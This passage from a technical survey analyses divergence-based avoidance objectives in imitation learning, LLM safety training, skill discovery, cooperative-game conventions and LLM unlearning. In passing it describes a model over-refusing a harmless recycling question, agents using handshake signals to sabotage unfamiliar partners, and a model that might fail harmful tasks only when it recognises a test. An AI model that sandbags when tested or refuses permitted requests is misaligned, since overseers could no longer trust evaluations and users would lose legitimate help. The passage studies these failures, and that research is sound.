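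But the formula fails when good demonstrators do something that bad ones never do. Suppose only good drivers flash their headlights. KL(ρ‖ρ_B) is then infinite for any learner that ever flashes its headlights. The exact objective therefore gives a perfect copy of the good drivers the same score, minus infinity, as a learner that flashes its headlights but otherwise copies only the good drivers' mistakes.

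The problem remains when the zeros are replaced with small probabilities. If good drivers flash their headlights in 1% of steps and bad drivers in one step out of 10¹², the weight on flashing at α = ½ is 0.01²/10⁻¹² = 10⁸, while everything else together has a weight of about 1. The best learner would therefore flash its headlights in almost every step. Anchoring the learner to the good data keeps it to things that good demonstrators do, but the learner can still settle on an irrelevant one.

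In practice, ContraDICE estimates the ratios with classifiers whose outputs stay between 0 and 1, which keeps the ratios finite. It also replaces an unstable exponential in the training objective with a linear lower bound. It trains its policy by weighted cloning of the good and unlabelled data. Hoang and colleagues tried keeping the exponential and clipping its input to the range −7 to 7. This prevented numerical errors but lowered performance, and on some tasks the learner failed completely.

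The tests of ContraDICE used 18 datasets of simulated locomotion and manipulation, each with one good run, 10 or 25 bad ones and a large unlabelled set. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert, ContraDICE averaged 94.1. With α = 0, which makes it ignore the bad data, it averaged 78.8. SafeDICE averaged 19.5, but it doesn't use the good run. Most of ContraDICE's score therefore comes from the anchor to the good run, and avoiding the bad runs adds about 15 points.

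Some of those 15 points may not come from the bad examples. Raising α also raises the exponent 1/(1 − α), which concentrates the learner on the most typical good behaviour. The exponent is 2.5 at the commonly used setting of α = 0.6. A fair test would raise the exponent without using any bad data. The experiment also isn't direct evidence about safety, because the scores measure success at the task and the "bad" runs were mostly random or mediocre.

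ContraDICE performed well over a broad range of α below 1, and the chosen values ran from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the task. Results were generally poor for α of 1 or more, but Hoang and colleagues had to change the training formula for those values, so the test doesn't show whether the high α was responsible. They also estimate that two to five bad runs are about as useful as one good run.

### Language models and their own answers

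A language model already gives many acceptable answers, so its own answers can serve as the anchor. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach because human-labelled "good" answers are often unreliable. In the datasets it examined, the preferred answers were only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones.

Their method, D2O, adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each answer y, DPO computes the score

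s(y) = β · log(π(y)/π0(y)),

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. Its loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. D2O keeps the rejected answer from the human data but replaces the preferred answer with the average score of 11 answers that the model wrote itself. To make these answers safer and more varied, Duan and colleagues added instructions to the prompts, including moral ones.

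Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 14,000 prompts. A reward model scored the harmfulness of the results, with lower scores being better, and GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's.

| Training | Harmfulness | Win rate over the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.36 | – |
| Gradient ascent on harmful answers | 1.21 | 20% |
| D2O's loss without the model's own answers | −0.91 | 34% |
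| Imitating the model's own instructed answers | −1.44 | 41% |
| D2O with answers sampled without instructions | 1.09 | 22% |
| D2O | −4.27 | 62% |

Gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of harmful answers, appears to have had little effect on the model at the strength tested. Duan and colleagues describe the result as catastrophic unlearning, but the model scored 38.63 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 38.61 before training. A low win rate can also include many ties, so it doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

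The other rows help estimate roughly how much each part of D2O contributes. Moving away from harmful answers with D2O's loss improved the harmfulness score by 2.3 points, and imitating the model's own instructed answers improved it by 2.8. D2O, which does both, improved it by 5.6, about the sum of the two. Imitation alone also reduced the MMLU score to 27.0, while D2O left it unchanged. The comparison isn't exact, because the imitation method uses a different loss and equal differences in a reward model's scores may not represent equal differences in harmfulness.

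The quality of the anchor matters as much as its presence. When the anchor answers were sampled without the instructions, D2O improved the score by only 0.3, less than it did with no anchor. This is probably because many of those answers were harmful, so the loss raised the probability of some harmful answers while lowering that of others. When Duan and colleagues applied ordinary DPO to the same data as D2O, the score was −2.97, so averaging over many anchor answers probably helped too.

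### Preference training as a classification task

Most safety training of language models uses pairs of better and worse answers. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* that the usual losses estimate a divergence between the safe and unsafe answers. KTO corresponds to total variation and BCO to Jensen-Shannon divergence, while DPO has a divergence of its own. They also introduce KLDO, which is based on Kullback-Leibler divergence.

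The JS case shows how this works. With σ for the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability, and s(y) as above, the loss is

−E_safe[log σ(s(y))] − E_unsafe[log σ(−s(y))].

This is the loss of a classifier that tells safe answers from unsafe ones. Its lowest possible value is 2 log 2 − 2 JS, as for the discriminator in the previous section. The language model acts as the discriminator, because s(y) depends only on how much training has changed the model's probabilities.

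The divergence in this formula is between two fixed sets of answers, so training can't increase it. If no answer appears in both sets, JS is already log 2 and the loss can approach zero. But the loss can get close to zero even if the model almost never gives the safe answers. Suppose a long safe answer has probability e⁻²⁰⁰ under the original model and β is 0.1. Raising its probability to e⁻¹⁷⁰ gives a score of 3 and reduces its part of the loss from 0.69 to 0.05, but the model still has a negligible chance of writing it. Nearly everything the model does write is outside the training data, and whether it is safe depends on how the network generalises.

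The examples a model generalises from matter. Haldar and colleagues find that safety training works better on pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer than on ordinary preference data. They also measure how clearly a model's internal representations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and report that models with a clearer separation resist attacks better. This is a correlation, but it concerns a difference that matters for safety, while the distance between two sets of texts may reflect only differences that don't.

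*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training with a reward. For each prompt, its method, f-GRPO, samples a group of answers and treats those with above-average reward as good and those with below-average reward as bad. No answer can be in both groups, so the divergence between them is always at its maximum. The divergence would be just as large if the reward model scored harmful answers higher, so all the information about safety comes from the reward.

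The reward can also be wrong. After training with GRPO, the standard method on which f-GRPO is based, a 1.5-billion-parameter model refused even a question about how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint. Haldar and colleagues therefore combined the reward with preference data made up of refusals and harmful answers. The table shows how often attacks from the SALAD benchmark succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter model.

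| Divergence between good and bad answers | Preference data only | Both | Learned reward only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TV | 39% | 30% | 88% |
| JS | 54% | 49% | 58% |
| Squared Hellinger | 39% | 38% | 70% |
| KL(good‖bad) | 57% | 52% | 78% |
| KL(bad‖good) | 9% | 5% | 35% |
| Chi-squared | 16% | 15% | 17% |

Adding preference data to the reward lowered the success rate for every divergence, from 58% to 31% on average. The data contain harmful answers as well as refusals, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor.

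The choice of divergence also made a large difference, but whether the divergence was bounded did not explain it. The two best are unbounded, and so is one of the worst. The losses also differ in how strongly training responds to different answers, which may matter more than whether they are bounded. The ranking depended partly on the model. On an average of several robustness measures, chi-squared was best for the larger model when training used only preference data, but fourth for the smaller one.

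### When a growing margin makes a model less safe

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose a model gives each of two refusals with probability 0.4 and a harmful answer with probability 0.2, and is trained to prefer the first refusal to the second. If the refusals' probabilities fall to 0.09 and 0.0009, the log-ratio between them rises from 0 to 4.6. The loss therefore falls, even though the probability of the harmful answer has risen to 0.91.

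*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement and shows that it happens in real models. In the simplest experiment, they trained OLMo-1B on one prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

A language model scores each word by multiplying a vector that represents the context by a vector for the word, and a higher product makes the word more likely. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This subtraction cancels whatever the two words share, including most of their negative meaning.

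In a made-up example with two-dimensional vectors, let "No" be (−1, 0.2), "Never" (−1.2, 0) and "Yes" (1, 0.2), where the first number stands for agreement. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.2, 0.2). Adding this to the context vector changes the score of "No" by −0.16, that of "Never" by −0.24 and that of "Yes" by +0.24. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

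Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They had each model write two answers to every prompt and trained it to prefer refusals over harmful answers. Because the models were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and the researchers used a reward model to choose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

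Razin and colleagues prevented the drop by adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, so the model could no longer succeed by making both answers unlikely.

Training with DPO on only the 5% of pairs whose two answers were least similar in the model's internal representation raised the refusal rate more than the extra term did, without any explicit anchor. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but using more than that lowered the refusal rate again.

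Most of the removed pairs contained either two refusals or two harmful answers. Training on either kind of pair alone lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full set. A preferred answer therefore seems to work as an anchor only if it differs from the rejected one in the respect that matters, which here is whether the model refuses.

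## What do agents do when they are rewarded for being different?

Diversity training rewards agents for behaving differently from one another, often with no other reward and never with a harmful policy to avoid, so it shows fairly directly how an optimiser increases a distance. When the distance can saturate, the agents often learn differences that a classifier can detect but that otherwise hardly matter.

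### Skills that differ by a centimetre

In unsupervised skill discovery, a simulated robot practises without a task, in the hope that what it learns will be useful later. At the start of each run, the program draws a skill z at random, and the policy π(a|s, z) then chooses actions based on both the state and the skill. The usual objective is the mutual information between skills and states, which measures how much a state reveals about the skill behind it. With N equally likely skills, it is

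I(S; Z) = (1/N) Σ_z KL(p(s|z)‖p(s)),

where p(s|z) is the distribution of states under skill z and p(s) is the average over all skills. For two skills, this is exactly the JS divergence between them. For N skills the maximum is log N, and the skills reach it as soon as no two of them share a state.

In practice, a discriminator q predicts the skill z from the state s, and the agent's reward is log q(z|s) − log p(z). *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) points out that this reward is zero if the discriminator assigns every skill the same probability regardless of the agent's behaviour. If the discriminator always assigns probability 1 to the correct skill, the reward is log N for N equally likely skills, or 2.77 for 16 skills, and no further change in behaviour can raise it.

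*CIC* (2022) gives the example of an agent with four skills that starts in a grid of 100 cells. It can maximise the mutual information by stepping to a different neighbouring cell for each skill, so it has no reason to visit the rest of the grid. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) describes the same problem for a robot arm, which can signal its skill by lifting its hand 9 cm or 10 cm. In one of the paper's experiments, the robot turned clockwise in much the same way for every skill. The proposed remedy is to add noise to the discriminator's input, so that a 1 cm difference is no longer enough to tell skills apart.

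The objective can also discourage exploration. The discriminator can't yet predict the skill from a new state, so the reward there is near zero, while the reward in familiar states is close to log N. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) mapped the rewards in a grid with two skills and found that new states had zero reward, even with perfect estimates of where each skill goes. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) calls this the "inherent pessimism" of the objective.

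Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on simulated robots in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. They trained a four-legged robot called Ant and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah with two mutual-information methods, DIAYN and DADS. DIAYN uses a discriminator to identify the skill from each state, while DADS rewards skills whose next state is easy to predict. With both methods, Ant mostly learned to hold different poses on the spot. On both robots, the first and last states of a run were closer together than when the robot acted at random, so training had made the robots move less, probably because a skill is easier to identify when the robot holds still than when it runs. Longer training also made the skills less useful for jumping hurdles.

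A common workaround is to show the discriminator only the robot's position on the floor, so that poses no longer count as differences. Robots trained this way with DIAYN and DADS learn to travel, but only because a person chose position as the difference to reward.

### Paying for distance travelled

Several methods replace mutual information with a Wasserstein distance or a similar measure, so the agent earns more reward for a larger difference between skills even when they are already easy to tell apart. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (Durugkar, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) measures distance by the number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. Its method, WIC, rewards each skill for getting far from its starting point and penalises it for heading the same way as another skill.

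VIC, a mutual-information method, looks only at where each skill starts and ends. In an open 15 × 15 grid, its four skills stopped once their end points were distinct, while WIC's went as far as they could. In a world of four connected rooms, each skill had 40 steps, enough to reach the room diagonally opposite. VIC's skills went to the corners of the room they started in, while WIC's went deep into the two adjoining rooms.

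Durugkar and colleagues also report results, which they call preliminary, from six Atari games in which the agents weren't shown the score. WIC scored higher than VIC and a related method on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pacman, and about the same on the other three. On Hero, WIC covered about as much of the game per episode as the other methods but still scored higher, so its advantage didn't come only from reaching more states.

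The method that Park, Choi and colleagues propose, LSD, learns a map φ from states to vectors and rewards the agent for

(φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)) · z,

where s_0 and s_T are the first and last states of a run. The map must satisfy ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y. Without this limit, training could raise the reward by inflating φ while the robot stood still. With it, the only way to keep earning more is to change the state by more.

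The researchers measured coverage by dividing the floor into unit squares and counting how many the robot entered in 200 runs. LSD covered more squares than any of the six other methods they tested on Ant and Humanoid, including versions designed to focus on position. Adding the limit on φ to DIAYN didn't help, because DIAYN's objective still didn't reward making φ larger.

LSD can also be satisfied trivially if its skills are badly encoded. Suppose the program represents each of N skills by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The average of these vectors isn't zero, so the robot can run to the same distant place for every skill and still earn a positive reward on average. Park and colleagues avoid this by shifting the vectors so they average to zero.

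### Which distance?

Plain Euclidean distance has its own weakness, which Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. It treats every part of the state alike, so an agent gets as much reward for waving its arm as for moving an object the same distance, and waving is much easier. In the Fetch simulations, where a robot arm faces an object on a table, LSD and DIAYN learned to move the arm and ignored the object.

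The CSD method makes a change count for more if the agent rarely produces it. A model predicts the next state and its variance, and the distance is the squared prediction error divided by that variance. Suppose the gripper's movements usually have a standard deviation of 5 cm and the kettle's have a standard deviation of 0.1 cm. Moving the gripper 5 cm then counts as 1, and moving the kettle 5 cm counts as 2,500. Once the agent moves the kettle regularly, the predicted variance grows and moving the kettle counts for less.

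The table shows the results in a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, such as opening the microwave or turning a light switch. Each method learned 16 skills without any information about the tasks, and a task counted as achieved if at least one of 50 runs completed it.

| Method | What it rewards | Tasks achieved, out of 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DADS | Mutual information | 0 |
| DIAYN | Mutual information | 4 |
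| LSD | Euclidean distance | 2 |
| CSD | Changes that are rare for the agent | 10 |

LSD did worse here than DIAYN, so removing the ceiling isn't enough if the distance measures the wrong things. CSD's distance works because rare changes in a kitchen tend to be difficult ones. This may not be true elsewhere. A language model's rarest outputs are mostly gibberish, which is why the nonsense string in the third section scored so high on KL.

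Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), Rho, Li and colleagues (2024) and others have since tried to build human judgement into the distance. In *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, Rho and colleagues have a language model describe each state and reward the robot for reaching states with different descriptions. With a prompt to consider only edible objects, their robot arm learned to move a banana and a tin of meat and left two other objects alone. In *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) find that distance-based methods still waste effort learning the same behaviour in several orientations. They get wider coverage by building in rotational symmetry.

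### Is the Wasserstein distance necessary?

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) studied METRA, a leading method that measures distance as the number of steps between states. They found that the way METRA learns its state representation, φ, closely approximates maximising a lower bound on mutual information. When they replaced that part of METRA with the bound itself, its performance on Ant didn't change. Their method, CSF, also learns φ by maximising the bound, and it performs about as well as METRA on most of six simulated tasks.

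But CSF doesn't reward the policy for mutual information alone. Let Δ be the change in φ during one step. The lower bound on mutual information is the average of

Δ · z − log E[exp(Δ · z′)],

where z′ is a randomly drawn skill. CSF and METRA reward the policy only for the first term. When Zheng and colleagues put the second term back, CSF failed to learn any useful skills on Ant.

The second term can cancel most of the extra reward for moving further. Suppose skills are directions in a plane and the agent always moves φ in the direction of its skill. If the length of Δ doubles from 5 to 10, the first term doubles, but the whole bound rises only from 1.70 to 2.06. At length 5 the skill is already easy to identify, so larger moves add little information about it. Dropping the second term restores the reward for moving further. The experiments therefore support Zheng and colleagues' claim that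 no Wasserstein distance is needed, but they also confirm that the plain mutual-information reward was the problem.

### Different routes, same strategy

Cooperative games offer a second test, because an agent that behaves differently affects its partner. Two players who train together often settle on a convention, such as who fetches the onions and who watches the stove, and then do badly with an unfamiliar partner. One remedy is to train agents with varied conventions, then train a final agent to work with all of them. To produce this variety, TrajeDi rewards the JS divergence between whole games played by different policies, while ADAP rewards the KL divergence between the policies' action distributions in each state.

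TrajeDi's reward has a maximum, and small differences in movement over a long game can bring the reward close to it. ADAP uses an unbounded divergence, KL, but still limits the reward for increasing it, because the loss is the average of exp(−KL). At a KL of 5, the loss is already 0.007, so any further increase in KL can lower it by at most that amount.

In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) use the game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, to illustrate the problem. Two pairs of cooks may divide the work identically and differ only in the paths they walk. The cooks could swap partners between pairs without any loss, yet both divergences treat the pairs as different.

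The game Blind Bandits was designed to isolate this problem. Two players each choose left or right three times without seeing the other's moves. They earn a reward S if the first player starts with left and the second ends with left, whatever their other moves are. They earn a different reward, G, for one exact sequence of moves. Of the 64 possible games, 16 earn S and one earns G. Two pairs that always play different S games have the maximum JS divergence, but the first player from either pair can still earn S with the second player from the other.

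Sarkar and colleagues used a version of ADAP to train two conventions, and both almost always ended at S. Raising the weight on diversity sometimes produced G but made training less stable. This is partly because ordinary training favors S, which players who move at random earn a quarter of the time, while they earn G once in 64 games. The divergence doesn't counter this tendency, because two S conventions satisfy it.

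### Handshakes

The researchers instead measure difference by its effect on the reward. They train conventions one after another, and each new one is rewarded for playing well with itself and penalized for playing well with an earlier convention, which they call cross-play. In Blind Bandits, another S convention gains nothing, because it plays as well with the first convention as with itself. Training reliably led the second convention to G.

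In games where players can see each other, however, policies learned to do badly in cross-play without changing strategy. For example, a cook might begin by putting a plate in an odd place, where a partner from the same convention would pick it up. If the plate stays where it is, the cook treats the partner as a stranger and sabotages the game. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. It barely lowers the score in normal play, and it can make two nearly identical conventions look incompatible.

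Their remedy, mixed-play, makes the handshake an unreliable signal. For a random number of steps at the start of a game, the program picks each player's moves from either the new convention or the old one. Both players then follow the new convention and earn reward for the rest of the game. A player who sees a failed handshake can no longer tell whether sabotage will be rewarded, because the partner may be about to cooperate. The full method, with both cross-play and mixed-play, is called CoMeDi.

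They tested the remedy on Balance Beam, a game in which two players stand on a line of five positions and move twice, trying to land on the same spot. The best possible score is 2, and stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. The first convention happened to suit partners who break ties by moving right, so a useful second convention would suit those who move left.

| Weight on mixed-play | Score with itself | Score with first convention | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Score with left-moving partner |
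| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

The convention in the top row scores lowest with the first convention, so it is the best if difference is the only measure. It gets that low score partly by stepping off the line, and it is the worst partner for the left-moving player. At a weight of 1, the remedy is too strong, and the second convention plays exactly like the first in 24% of games. ADAP also produced a second convention that leaned left and scored 1.048 with the left-moving partner, but it scored only 1.808 with itself.

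Mixed-play works only if repeating a handshake lowers the players' reward. Sarkar and colleagues note that if players can signal without losing reward, they can identify each other again at every step and keep sabotaging strangers. A safety objective that rewards a model for failing at harmful tasks could have a similar weakness, since the model might learn to fail only when it recognises the test.

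### Playing with people

Sarkar and colleagues then trained agents for Overcooked and had 25 people play with them in two kitchens. One agent had trained only with itself. Each of the others had learned from eight conventions produced by ADAP, cross-play alone or CoMeDi. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in a 40-second round.

| Source of the agent's training | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
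| --- | --- | --- |
| Itself only | 2.08 | 3.68 |
| ADAP | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Cross-play alone | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |

In the Cramped Room, the agent trained on ADAP's conventions did worse than the one trained without variety. CoMeDi did better than every other agent in both kitchens. In the Coordination Ring it also did better than an expert human, who averaged 3.25 with a separate group of eight players, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.045).

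ADAP may have done poorly partly because some of its conventions were weak. In the Coordination Ring, its conventions scored from 0 to 4.97 when playing with themselves, while CoMeDi's scored from 4.92 to 5.99. An agent learns little from copying a pair of cooks who never deliver a soup, even though they differ from a pair who do. The researchers tried to even out the scores by lowering the weight on diversity, but this didn't work.

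CoMeDi's varied conventions also included ones that people follow. In the Cramped Room, 16 of the 25 people mostly followed its fifth convention and eight its second. None mostly followed the first, which came from ordinary training. But CoMeDi wasn't always better with simulated partners. With a partner trained partly on human data, in a kitchen with an unequal layout, it scored 2.94, while the agent trained only with itself scored 4.52.

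Sarkar and colleagues didn't test TrajeDi, because TrajeDi trains its conventions together with a single agent that must play well with all of them, which indirectly makes the conventions more compatible with one another. They used ADAP to represent both methods, since the two diversity terms are very similar in practice. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) tested TrajeDi, also in Overcooked. The partners in that study had the same final goal but had received different bonuses along the way, such as for picking up a dish or standing near a pot. Powell and colleagues compared one TrajeDi agent, a vote among ten TrajeDi agents trained with the same bonuses, and a vote among ten trained with different bonuses.

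| Kitchen | One TrajeDi agent | Ten, same bonuses | Ten, different bonuses (best method) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random3 | 20.6 | 67.4 | 131.4 |
| Random0_Medium | 15.0 | 36.2 | 59.3 |
| Unident_S | 22.5 | 35.8 | 78.5 |

Voting accounts for much of the gain, but varying the bonuses raised the score by a further 64% to 119%. Rewarding JS had evidently not produced all the differences that mattered to these partners. All the agents used TrajeDi's JS term, so the experiment doesn't show whether that term helped.

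### Difference without harmlessness

These agents earned reward for being different, not for being harmless. A robot that strikes poses instead of walking is useless rather than dangerous, so the experiments can't show how often an avoidance objective would leave harm in place. They do show that optimisers find easy ways to be different in practice, even when the designers wanted something else, and that this can happen with a test based on reward as well as with a divergence.

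Skills start almost identical, so the objective usefully pushes them apart at first, whereas two chat models from different companies start close to the maximum TV distance.

Larger distances can also come with more harm. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang et al.) found that METRA made HalfCheetah roll over more than half the time, which could damage a real robot. When a similar robot learned from camera images, it flipped in over 70% of episodes. The robot trained with LSD rarely flipped in that test, but only because it hardly moved.

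Their method, FoG, multiplies METRA's reward by a score for each state. If the program can read the robot's joint angles and position, ChatGPT or Claude writes the scoring rule. For camera images, an image-recognition model compares each image with phrases such as "agent flips over". The score is 1 for acceptable states and 0 for the rest, so the agent gets no reward for a step into a bad state, however far it takes the robot. In the camera test, FoG almost eliminated flipping and covered about as much ground as METRA. An agent rewarded only for the score hardly learned to move.

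The score can go wrong. DoDont, an earlier method, learns its score from demonstrations of good and bad behaviour. In the camera test, its classifier used the colour of the ground to tell normal postures from flips, and the robot still flipped in more than 35% of episodes. A simple hand-written rule did better than FoG when the task was to stay out of one half of the track. In each case, the robot learned what to avoid from the score, and the distance only rewarded it for moving.

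## Does a large distance on the forget set show that a model has unlearned?

A large distance on the forget set shows that a model no longer answers as it did. Gibberish, refusals, and the same facts in other words can all produce a large distance, so the distance is weak evidence about what information the model retains.

In unlearning, the forget set is the material to remove, which may be private, copyrighted or dangerous, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The exact solution is to train a new model on the retain set alone, but this usually costs too much for a large language model, so developers fine-tune the existing model instead. Researchers who can afford to retrain use the retrained model as the standard of comparison.

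*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of unlearning in which one question is who was the first person executed in the Salem witch trials. The answer is Bridget Bishop. To make a model forget the trials, a method can train it away from that answer, in which case any other output counts as success. It can train the model towards a fixed refusal, such as "No idea". Or it can try to reproduce the behaviour of a model retrained without the forget set, which would probably name somebody else. Only this last aim fits the definition of unlearning, which is to behave as if the forget set had never been in the training data.

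### Why gradient ascent collapses

The simplest way to move a model away from its old answers is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers −log π(y|x), the loss on the recorded answer y to a question x, while gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set. If B now stands for the distribution of recorded answers, the average loss is KL(B‖π) plus a constant, so it has no maximum.

When a model chooses between answers with a softmax, gradient ascent pushes hardest on the answers that the model has already stopped giving. The gradient of log π(y|x) with respect to the score of answer y is 1 − π(y|x), which is 0.1 when the answer has a probability of 0.9 and 0.999 when its probability has fallen to 0.001.

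Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, measured the damage on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors and then tried to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are fictional, it is easy to retrain a model that has never encountered the forgotten ones. TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that compares the unlearned and retrained models' scores on the forget questions, so a high value means that the test found no clear difference.

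When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth training step and then got drastically worse. On the larger tasks, its forget quality never reached 0.05, the threshold for meaningful forgetting. The model eventually wrote gibberish. Its KL divergence from the original model on the forget set grew very rapidly, so the model was moving away from both its old answers and the retrained model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a larger divergence on the forget set isn't necessarily better and may be an unsuitable objective to maximise, although an earlier method had maximised it.

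*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) also attributes the collapse to the unbounded loss. It instead trains the model to give every possible next token equal probability, a target the model can reach, so training has a stopping point. But a model that had never read about Salem would still write English sentences, so this target is also far from the retrained model.

### A weaker push on forgotten answers

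The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, negative preference optimization (NPO), is the DPO loss with the preferred answer left out. For each answer in the forget set, the loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + rᵝ), where r = π(y|x)/π0(y|x)

and π0 is the model before unlearning. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight,

W = 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ).

The weight is 1 at the start of training, when r = 1. At β = 1, an answer that has become a thousand times less likely has a weight of 0.002. At β = 0.1, the same answer still has a weight of 0.67, and the weight falls to 0.013 only when r reaches e⁻⁵⁰. A 50-token answer reaches that value if each of its tokens becomes e times less likely. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

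The NPO loss can't fall below zero, but training can keep moving the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in logistic regression, the distance the weights move grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the distance by 100 under gradient ascent and roughly doubles it under NPO. The proof assumes that the forget examples are nearly unrelated to one another and that there are no more of them than the model has weights.

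On TOFU, only NPO and its variants had a forget quality above 0.05 when 5% of the authors had to be forgotten. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set exceeded 0.05 while keeping most of the model's usefulness. Its answers about the forgotten authors were fluent sentences with the wrong facts, much like those of a model never trained on them. Putting more weight on the retain set also improved forget quality, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves the form of the answers while NPO changes the facts in them. The retain set seems to anchor the model here, as acceptable examples did in avoidance training.

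A forget quality above 0.05 is weaker evidence of unlearning than it sounds, especially on the smallest task. That task removes 1% of the authors and compares only 40 questions, so the test detects a difference only if the two cumulative distributions are about 0.30 apart at some point. The 10% task uses 300 questions, so a gap of about 0.11 is enough.

NPO's loss also depends only on the recorded wording. Suppose a model starts 999 answers in 1,000 with "Okay" but otherwise answers as before, so it still names Bridget Bishop every time. Each recorded answer becomes a thousand times less likely, and at β = 1 the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.002, close to its minimum of zero.

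### A template answer to move towards

FLAT, the method in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment* (2024), pairs each forget question with a template answer, such as a refusal. Like D2O, it gives the model something to say as well as something to avoid. It needs neither retain data nor a reference model. Training maximises an estimate of an f-divergence between the template answers and the old ones, and *GUARD* (2025) writes the loss as

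−g\*(P_template) + f\*(g\*(P_old)),

where P is the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of an answer. The functions g\* and f\* depend on the divergence. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) names KL, JS and Pearson's divergence, which is chi-squared, among the options.

The choice of divergence changes how hard the loss pushes on each probability. The table gives the slopes from the functions commonly used for these divergences in GAN training. Each range runs from the slope at the worst value of P to the slope at the best.

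| Divergence | Push towards the template | Push against the old answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL | 1 throughout | 1 to 0.37 |
| Chi-squared | 1 throughout | 1.5 to 1 |
| JS | 0.5 to 0.27 | 0.73 to 0.5 |

The loss is bounded for all three divergences because P lies between 0 and 1. So even with KL, the loss can't grow without limit as it can in gradient ascent. Gradient ascent uses the logarithm of the probability, which has no lower limit, while FLAT uses the probability itself.

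Averaging over tokens creates another easy way to satisfy the objective without removing the answer. Suppose the answer is "The first person executed was Bridget Bishop", each word is one token, and the model starts out certain of all seven. If training reduces the probability of only the name to zero, P_old falls to 5/7, or 0.71. If it does this to only the first five words, P_old falls to 0.29. The loss therefore rewards changing the words around the name more than removing the name.

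### A refusal as the target

JensUn, the method Singh and colleagues introduce, minimises JS divergence rather than maximising it. On the forget set, it minimises the divergence between the model's next-token distribution and a refusal, "No idea", which it repeats or cuts to the length of the old answer. On the retain set, it minimises the divergence from the original model. Both terms measure closeness to a specific target, so the harmful copy from the second section would score badly on the forget set.

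At the start of training the model almost never says "No idea", so JS is close to its maximum and its gradient is close to zero. In imitation learning this was a defect. Singh and colleagues argue that it helps here. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next token of the refusal. They prove that the total size of the gradient, over the scores of all possible tokens, is

2(1 − q) for KL and q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q) for JS.

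| q | JS from the refusal | Gradient of KL | Gradient of JS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.693 | 2.00 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 0.665 | 1.98 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 1.80 | 0.216 |
| 0.5 | 0.216 | 1.00 | 0.275 |
| 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.20 | 0.067 |

The retain term's gradient is exactly zero at the start, because the model hasn't yet moved from the original. Under KL, the forget term starts at full strength, so the model changes a lot before the retain term has much effect. In the experiments, the model's general quality dropped early and never recovered. Under JS, the forget and retain gradients grow together.

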